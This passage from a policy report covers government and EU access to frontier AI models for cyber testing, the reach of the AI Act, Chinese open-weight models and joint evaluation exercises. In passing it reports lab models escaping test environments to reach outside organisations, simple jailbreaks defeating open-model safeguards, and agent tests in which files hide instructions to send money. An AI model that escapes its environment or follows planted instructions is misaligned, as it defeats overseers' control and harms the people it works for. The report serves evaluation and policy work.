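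US export controls on Mythos 5, which lasted from 12 to 30 June, then hindered the talks. After the controls ended, ENISA still had to wait until September for access. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that the agency had previously received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether ENISA had GPT-6 Astra before the public did.

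Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got access three months after the first selected partners. Mythos 5, the model it received, was no longer the newest. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, and the agency still had no access to that version, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By 10 September, 156 days had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *The Oracle's Gambit* had estimated that defenders should have about 168 days of exclusive access to that model, so ENISA would have had about 12 days left.

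By early December, there was still no public confirmation that ENISA had received Mythos 5.1, or Mythos 5.2, which followed in November.

### Why it took so long

One possible explanation is that the EU was an unproven evaluator. AISI had been testing models since 2023, while ENISA and the AI Office had no comparable record, and CEPA pointed out that Europe had no secure facility for the work. This may well have mattered in April, but the explanation is less convincing by September, when OpenAI had already given ENISA GPT-6 Astra. ENISA's version may have had the normal safeguards, though, in which case OpenAI was taking a smaller risk.

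Anthropic said it was concerned about misuse. Attackers would want to know about any unrepaired flaws the model finds, and ENISA works with 27 governments, which could make leaks more likely. An article in The Next Web suggested that limits on sharing findings with member states were probably among the sticking points, although neither side disclosed what the sticking points were. However, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in early June. If it could vet that many companies and utilities, it could presumably vet one agency. Fear of leaks therefore probably explains some of the conditions better than it explains the length of the delay.

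Anthropic may also have wanted to keep its distance from a regulator. It turned down the meeting in May, and it gave the model to ENISA, which cannot fine it, while the AI Office has no known access. CEPA's point about disclosure duties gives it a motive. But Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, and it made its offer to ENISA two months before the AI Office's powers began. In May, Regnier had said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos once it had those powers, and that warning may have helped prompt the offer.

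American policy explains part of the wait, because ENISA could not have used Mythos 5 between 12 and 30 June, whatever it had agreed with Anthropic. But those 18 days are a small part of the 101 between Bloomberg's report and Regnier's confirmation, and 72 of the 101 came after the controls ended. American officials were clearing trusted partners for some models during most of that time, so ENISA might have needed their approval, though no public source confirms this.

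The case that American policy limited access is stronger for Mythos 5.1. Neither ENISA nor AISI had access, despite their very different records as evaluators, which suggests a common cause. Anthropic's initial decision to limit the model to American organisations also suggests that American policy played a part. Overall, Anthropic's own caution seems the most likely main cause in the spring, and the US government's wishes the most likely in September. The long gap in July and August is the hardest to explain from public evidence.

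### Does the Act reach a model that is not on sale in Europe?

Regnier's warning assumed that the AI Office could demand Mythos after 2 August. Article 92 of the Act provides a way to compel access, but it applies to a "general-purpose AI model" and its "provider", terms whose definitions depend on the EU market. Two accounts of the Act oversimplify this. The Next Web wrote in June that the Act had no mechanism to compel an American company to share its most powerful model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote in August that the Commission could evaluate models before release.

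The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is anyone who develops a model and places it on the market, for payment or free of charge. Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* reproduces the original 2024 wording of both definitions. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity.

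Fable 5 is easy to bring under the Act because Anthropic sold it to European customers. A model that only Anthropic's staff and American partners use is much harder to include, since nobody has supplied it in the EU. On this reading, the AI Office probably could not have demanded access to Mythos Preview in April, even if its powers had already begun. For the same reason, it probably could not have demanded access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

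A restricted preview with European members falls between these cases. From June, Glasswing included organisations in France and Germany, and The Next Web reports a participant price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That looks a lot like commercial supply for use in the EU, and the definition does not require a public launch. Anthropic could reply that a small, monitored programme is still part of development, and no court has settled the point. The Commission has not clarified it either, and on 11 September it would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

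If the Commission's case is strongest once European organisations have the model, the law gives a cautious developer a reason to leave them out of a preview. European defenders would then wait longer for access because of rules meant to protect them. There is no evidence that Anthropic reasoned this way about Mythos 5.1, and American policy is enough to explain their exclusion in that case.

There is a reasonable argument for reading the Act more widely. Providers have to notify the Commission while a model is still in development, which makes little sense if the Act doesn't cover anything before launch. The power to keep a model off the market also implies that the Commission can sometimes act before release. These provisions are most useful when the developer plans to sell the model in Europe, and much less useful when it does not. Notifying the Commission that a model exists also does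 not give it permission to test the model.

### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office began by sending formal information requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

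OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in one accident. Anthropic reported another at the end of July, saying its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. When journalists asked about the OpenAI case on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

In October, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information about the incidents. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient.

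Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The companies can point to the exemption for research. The Commission could answer that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to people familiar with its thinking. That argument would be stronger if the models involved, or closely related ones, were already on sale in the EU, because the duty to assess risks would clearly apply to the models on sale.

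By 4 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings, a decision on the research exemption would matter beyond these two incidents, because it could determine whether the AI Office can ask about models that companies use internally for months before anyone outside sees them.

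### A partner's access and a regulator's access

ENISA's terms with Anthropic are not public. The table assumes that they resemble the general terms of Project Glasswing.

| | ENISA as a Glasswing partner | The AI Office as a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement with Anthropic | Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act |
| Purpose | Finding and repairing software flaws | Checking compliance and investigating systemic risks |
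| Access | Sending requests to the model and reading its answers | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to the weights |
| Monitoring | Anthropic monitors use | The Commission can have logging switched off |
| If the developer refuses | No legal remedy | Fines, and possibly restriction or recall |
| Known use by early December 2026 | Testing Mythos 5 since September | Requests for information |

The AI Office's powers would not have given European defenders what they wanted in April. Article 92 allows access only for an evaluation, so the Commission could not use the model to scan a bank's payment software or share it with power companies. ENISA can do such defensive work within Glasswing's terms, but it cannot make Anthropic correct a weak safeguard, and it loses access if Anthropic or the US government withdraws it.

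American export controls could also block a formal demand from Brussels. Under the June directive, Anthropic would have broken American law by giving Mythos 5 to AI Office staff, nearly all of whom are presumably foreign nationals. The Commission could have fined the company for refusing, but a fine would not have given the AI Office access to the model. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle such conflicts. It also points to the Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which aims to improve Europe's own evaluation capacity and set up regular access to advanced models.

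### Who would do the testing?

The AI Office would struggle to use deep access if it got it. The unit that enforces these rules had 36 people when its powers began in August, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In April, some AI Office officials told Politico that the office was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, more than four times the number in August.

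Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. Part-time advisers also cannot replace a team that can run hundreds of cyber tests in a week.

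The Commission can also hire evaluators, but it must consider whether they had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but METR, Apollo Research and Irregular gained much of their experience through agreements with developers. The rule does not automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

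## Chinese open-weight models: testing after release

Nobody needs permission to test a model that anyone can download. When the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, any government body, including AISI and the EU's AI Office, could start testing it that day, and attackers could start using it.

### What a download changes

The head start from early access ends when somebody publishes an open-weight model that is about as good as the closed one. AISI's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

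Many of a developer's protections also stop working at this point. Filters, monitoring and user bans depend on controlling access, so they don't work on a copy that someone runs on their own computers. A model's training to refuse dangerous requests comes with the weights, but users can often undo it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, AISI only had to repeat the request a few times to get it to comply.

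Governments without testing agreements gain the most from being able to download a model. They can switch off any remaining safeguards, look inside the model and run it as often as their computers allow. Testing can also be cheap, although attackers pay the same prices. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at its cyber range "The Last Ones" cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

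Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai said it had built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training remains when others run the model on their own machines.

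GLM-5.3's safeguards seem to offer little protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic conducted this research on a competitor's model, so some caution is reasonable, but CAISI had already pointed out that users who host GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards.

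### What Chinese authorities see first

Chinese regulators review some AI services before the public can use them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. The company submits its own assessment, along with material such as its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. The provincial internet regulator and then the national one review the filing and can try out the service.

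These tests are mainly about what the model says. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical document from February 2024, sets out the details, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination, privacy infringement and violations of business ethics. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The refusal rate must be at least 95% for the first set and no more than 5% for the second.

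None of these thresholds measures whether a model can break into a computer network. The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for them, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only published weights might not have to file. Chinese agencies may run separate, secret tests of cyber abilities, but the filing rules don't require them.

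The Chinese companies and researchers who tested GLM-5.3 with Z.ai probably knew more about the model than CAISI or AISI could, both during the trials before launch and for two weeks afterwards. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the testers included Qi An Xin, Venustech, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, and researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities. They reported 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Windows, macOS and Android. The arrangement looks a lot like a Chinese version of Project Glasswing.

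### How CAISI tests Chinese models

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given CAISI or AISI a model before its launch. CAISI has signed testing agreements with American companies. Its mandate, as NIST describes it, counts Chinese models among "adversary" systems and includes looking for hidden backdoors in them. Z.ai seems unlikely to volunteer a model on those terms.

CAISI began evaluating Chinese models in 2025, when President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish such evaluations. It started with DeepSeek and found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In November 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In 2026, AISI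 found the reverse on cost when it compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5. Tasks that both models solved every time cost $0.28 each with DeepSeek and $12.50 with Claude, at the developers' advertised prices.

In 2026, CAISI tested several Chinese models in quick succession. The dates show how little time it had before the weights came out.

| Model | Launch | Weights | CAISI's results | Results relative to weights |
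|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 16 June | 8 July, published 17 July | 22 days after |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Due by 27 July | 23 July | 4 days before the due date |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About 28 August | 17 September | About 20 days after |

The Kimi K3 results were the only ones published before the weights were due for release, and CAISI and UK AISI had to run a narrower test to publish them in time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to a selection of their cyber tests. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark, so its margin of error is wider than those of the other models.

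That benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must turn each flaw into an attack, and earns credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program or reading its memory. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3 because its safeguards never stopped it from attempting the tasks.

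The difference was largest at the last step, code execution. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models averaged 20. Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, because the test covered only 41 flaws.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The first model to complete it was Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts and which Anthropic announced exactly 100 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish these success rates, but Mythos Preview also got further on average (22 steps).

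The reassuring part of the Kimi K3 result held for about a month. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, more than double that of GLM-5.2. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, a post on a web-hosting company's blog, that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its assessment of 17 September. That assessment is CAISI's most recent of a Chinese model on NIST's list.

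Other testers took longer. On 29 October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. The next day, Japan's AI Safety Institute published tests in which the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That agrees with Z.ai's own figures, but by then anyone had been able to download the model for two months.

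According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and argued that this weakened the case for banning open models. The absence of such reports is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the weights had been out for less than six weeks, and victims often can't tell which tools an attacker used.

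### Three estimates of the lag

AISI's July estimate of the lag, 4 to 7 months, combines two kinds of test. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. On the longer attacks in the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and a model can get stuck for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. The earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months came from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

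Epoch AI's estimate, published on 16 October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of AISI's range. In December, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated a much shorter lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using general benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He put the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

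| | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General benchmarks | About 3 months |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. A model can be further behind the frontier overall than on a specific kind of task, or the reverse. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

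DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag varies even more between tests. CAISI put it about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at hacking at the time.

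CAISI's overall figure covers cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate task difficulty and model ability together, roughly as exam boards do with questions and students. On its scale, every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 10% chance of solving a task would have about a 53% chance with 400 more points. Converting a gap in points into months depends on how fast the American models were improving at the time, so the same gap can mean a different lag a year later.

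Raschka compared open models only with publicly available closed models. This makes the lag look shorter, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept their strongest cyber models from ordinary customers for weeks or months. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, but this is harder with AISI's private tasks.

The lag also depends on the end date used to measure it. Suppose GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits, as Blanco's figures suggest. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, so the lag from release to release is 4.7 months. But on 16 October, the closed model that the best open model matched was 6.3 months old. Both figures are correct, and the second grows every day until a better open model comes out. This could account for much of the difference between AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates,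 though that is a guess about how Epoch AI measured the lag.

The frontier also moved in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open models would match them, since GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before the jump. GLM-5.3 came close to the April models within five months, at least on exploits. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. Closed models first solved any of its long attack scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved at least one by the summer.

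For a government worried about cyberattacks, 4 to 7 months seems the best range to plan with, because two groups that measured cyber skills specifically both got results within it. Raschka's figure of three months is a reason not to count on the upper end.

### A warning-time calculation

We can use the lag to estimate how many months of warning early access gives a government. Warning time here means the time between a government's first test results and the day a model with the same capability is free to download. The following example is illustrative and uses rounded inputs.

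Suppose a government with early access gets a closed model *a* months before its first release to anyone outside the developer and government. General release comes *r* months after that first release, and an open equivalent arrives *L* months after it. Testing takes *t* months. The government with early access has its results *t* − *a* months after the first release, so its warning time before the open equivalent arrives is *L* + *a* − *t* months. A government that has to wait for general release has its results *r* + *t* months after the first release, so its warning time is *L* − *r* − *t* months.

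For *a*, one month is the most the June executive order allows the US government. For *r*, two months is roughly the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. For *t*, one month is a little more than the 22 days between the release of GLM-5.2 and the completion of CAISI's assessment. NIST (2026) published the assessment nine days later.

| Open equivalent arrives after | Warning with early access | Warning without it |
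|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka's lag) | 3 months | None |
| 4 months (AISI's lower figure) | 4 months | 1 month |
| 7 months (AISI's upper figure) | 7 months | 4 months |

Early access gives a government *a* + *r* more months to prepare, or three in this example, however long the lag is. Those three months matter much more when the lag is short. A government that waited still has four months to prepare if the lag is seven months, but if the lag is three months, it gets its results on the day everybody else gets the capability.

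The dates in 2026 fit the lower end of this reasonably well. AISI published its results for Mythos Preview on 13 April, 137 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. A government that started testing Fable 5 at its launch on 9 June and took a month would have had about 50 days left before GLM-5.3 came out. American export controls made the model unavailable for 19 of those days, leaving about 31. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was confirmed on 10 September, almost two weeks after GLM-5.3 came out.

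### Where the calculation could go wrong

The biggest problem is deciding what counts as "equivalent". In July, Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network but could not finish a single browser exploit on ExploitBench. Whether Mythos-level hacking was free to download that month depends on which of these abilities someone cares about. A government worried about small businesses with weak networks should probably treat open-weight models as equivalent from an earlier date than one worried about browsers.

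The calculation also assumes that a late test is as good as an early one. A government that tested Fable 5 as an ordinary customer might not have got a reliable result within a month, because of filters and usage caps. Some models never go on general sale, and a government without access to them can only test the open equivalent, so its results arrive a month too late rather than a month early.

However, a government without access could act on AISI's published results in April, which would give it nearly as much warning time as Britain had.

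A more serious failure would be an open model that reached a dangerous capability before any closed model did. There would then be no closed model to test in advance, and *L* would be zero for everyone. The American and British governments would be in the same position as Japan or the Netherlands, getting their results *t* months after the weights were released. A two-week delay like Z.ai's would help a little, but CAISI needed 34 days from the launch of GLM-5.3 to publish its assessment. A short first look, like the one at Kimi K3, could be done in two weeks if the tests were ready and the developer's hosting allowed them.

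Even a correct warning time only marks the start and end of the warning period, and repairs take time too. The ECB gave the largest euro area banks until 31 October to submit their plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. By that date, GLM-5.3 had been publicly available to download for two months.

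## Joint testing: who designs the tests and who runs them

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its tests of GLM-5.3 two months after the weights came out. It belongs to an international network of ten government bodies that have tested models together. The other nine come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

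The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was the only African country to join, represented by its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sign of a stronger focus on the science of testing. The new name also drops the word "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes.

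The members differ a lot in size. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts Britain's AISI at about 200 staff, CAISI and the EU's AI Office at about 60 each, and Japan's own institute at about 30, some of them part-time.

### Three exercises

The network has published reports on three joint exercises. The AI Security Institute says the exercises were meant to improve members' testing methods. None of the reports mentions an unreleased model, so the exercises could teach members how to test but gave them no early warning. The scores are for models from 2024 and 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

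*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first joint test, a pilot in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on the same school maths problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. After comparing code and transcripts, the three teams found that their software had read the model's answers differently and allowed answers of different lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

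A reading test produced a larger gap, which came from differences in method rather than a mistake. The American team got a score of 82.7, Singapore's got 77.5 and Britain's got 73.3. The American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent longer improving the instructions. A government that sees only another government's score can't tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the tester's effort. The American institute also ran a test in 14 languages, in which the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili.

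For the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, Singapore and Japan led a study of safeguards in ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, copyright and jailbreaking, and Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model marked the answers, and then reviewers at the members' institutes marked those in their own languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

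The reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. No language scored more than about 10 to 15% below English. Jailbreaking prompts were the most effective at drawing unacceptable answers, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model answered only about half of them acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category.

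The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Kiswahili. It most often misjudged answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

Some disagreements were about what counts as harm, so whoever defines harm decides part of the score. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, and one prompt meant to test copyright violations used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

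Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand. It ran two benchmarks on Mistral Large, one of them written by France, and collected more than 130,000 samples, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Japan and South Korea translated the tasks, and other members helped analyse the results.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The fraud and leak tests used 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. In some tasks the user asked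 for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger.

One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%, both much lower than in the earlier exercise. Dangerous behaviour only partly explains the low scores, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by using its tools incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution.

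Two automated judges marked the agents' work. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

### From testing to guidance

There is no sign of a fourth exercise. Japan's March 2026 report lists only these three, and Japan AISI's *活動(International)*, a running list of its international work, shows none after July 2025. The members discussed guidance and open questions when they met in Seoul in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute does not mention a new joint test in its account of the meeting.

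The network has begun writing down what its members agree on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, it published a list of principles in February 2026, one of which is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. In July, it published its first full guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in which it tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. It had learned this lesson twice in its own exercises.

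The guidance leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, so it doesn't cover the kind of cyber range on which AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra. The members plan to work on agents next. The guidance also gives no advice on what an evaluator with little money should do first. France's institute has since suggested first identifying the decision the test is meant to inform, then running a light test, and testing further only if that finds something.

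### Two kinds of authority

The exercises let ten governments take part in testing, but didn't give them all the same role. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues study this difference in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026). They work at Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa and the Centre for AI Security and Access.

They call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests over many years. An institute that publishes freely but loses its computers when a grant ends would meet only part of this definition.

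The framework has four dimensions. Power is control over the evaluation. Access covers the terms on which evaluators can use the resources, such as for how long, and whether they run the model themselves or only see someone else's results. Adequacy means the test is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform. Independence is the evaluators' freedom to choose what to test, publish the results and continue without anyone's approval.

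Adan and colleagues divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what the evaluators test and how. It includes setting the rules, such as the definition of harm and the scoring method, and supplying content, such as tasks and translations. An institute can supply content without setting the rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs. A research grant counts as the evaluator's own while it lasts, but free computing credits from a company count only partly, because the company can withdraw them.

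An institute can have one kind of authority and lack the other, which gives four configurations.

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or the evaluator in part | Others | Kenya in the July 2025 exercise |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | AfroBench, a test of models in 64 African languages |
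| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office in the July 2025 exercise |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that works on speech recognition |

The configurations need different remedies. More computing power would help AfroBench a great deal but Kenya less, because Kenya would still work under another institute's rules.

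### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record each institute's role in each exercise. This gave 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. Seven are blank because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders, which leaves 22 with usable evidence.

In all eight cases where an institute led an exercise or part of one, it also ran models. Britain and Singapore did both every time. Of the other 14 records, only five show an institute running models. Two are Australia's, and the other three are from the third exercise. In that exercise, France tried a different prompt for the automated judge, South Korea compared models of different sizes, and the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing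 exercise* (2025).

Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs. Canada did translation, review and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi, which is similar to what Kenya did for Kiswahili. Canada is rich and has many AI researchers, so money alone can't explain who runs the models.

### Kenya's role

In the February 2025 exercise, Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. By July they were also designing tests. They wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, which made up about one in eight of the fraud tasks. They also wrote the simulated tools for those ten. The other fraud tasks and the leak tasks came from public collections, though the organisers adapted many of them and wrote some of the tools by hand.

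Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, Moonshot, and supplied the marking guide. The report lists Kenyan staff as co-authors, but there is no record of them running a model.

If Kenya wanted to test whether a new model would help criminals write phishing messages in Kiswahili, it would already have suitable tasks and people who can mark the answers. It would still need access to the model, enough computing power to run the tests, and either more reviewers or an automated judge that works in Kiswahili. In the exercise, automated judges disagreed with human reviewers up to 41% of the time, which would mean about 64 disagreements in 156 tasks. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice the judges' errors, but Singapore controlled the judges' instructions.

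### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues checked whether the pattern was wider by looking for AI evaluations concerning Africa between November 2022 and December 2025. They examined 47 sources in detail and kept 12 projects, including Kenya's part in the two later exercises.

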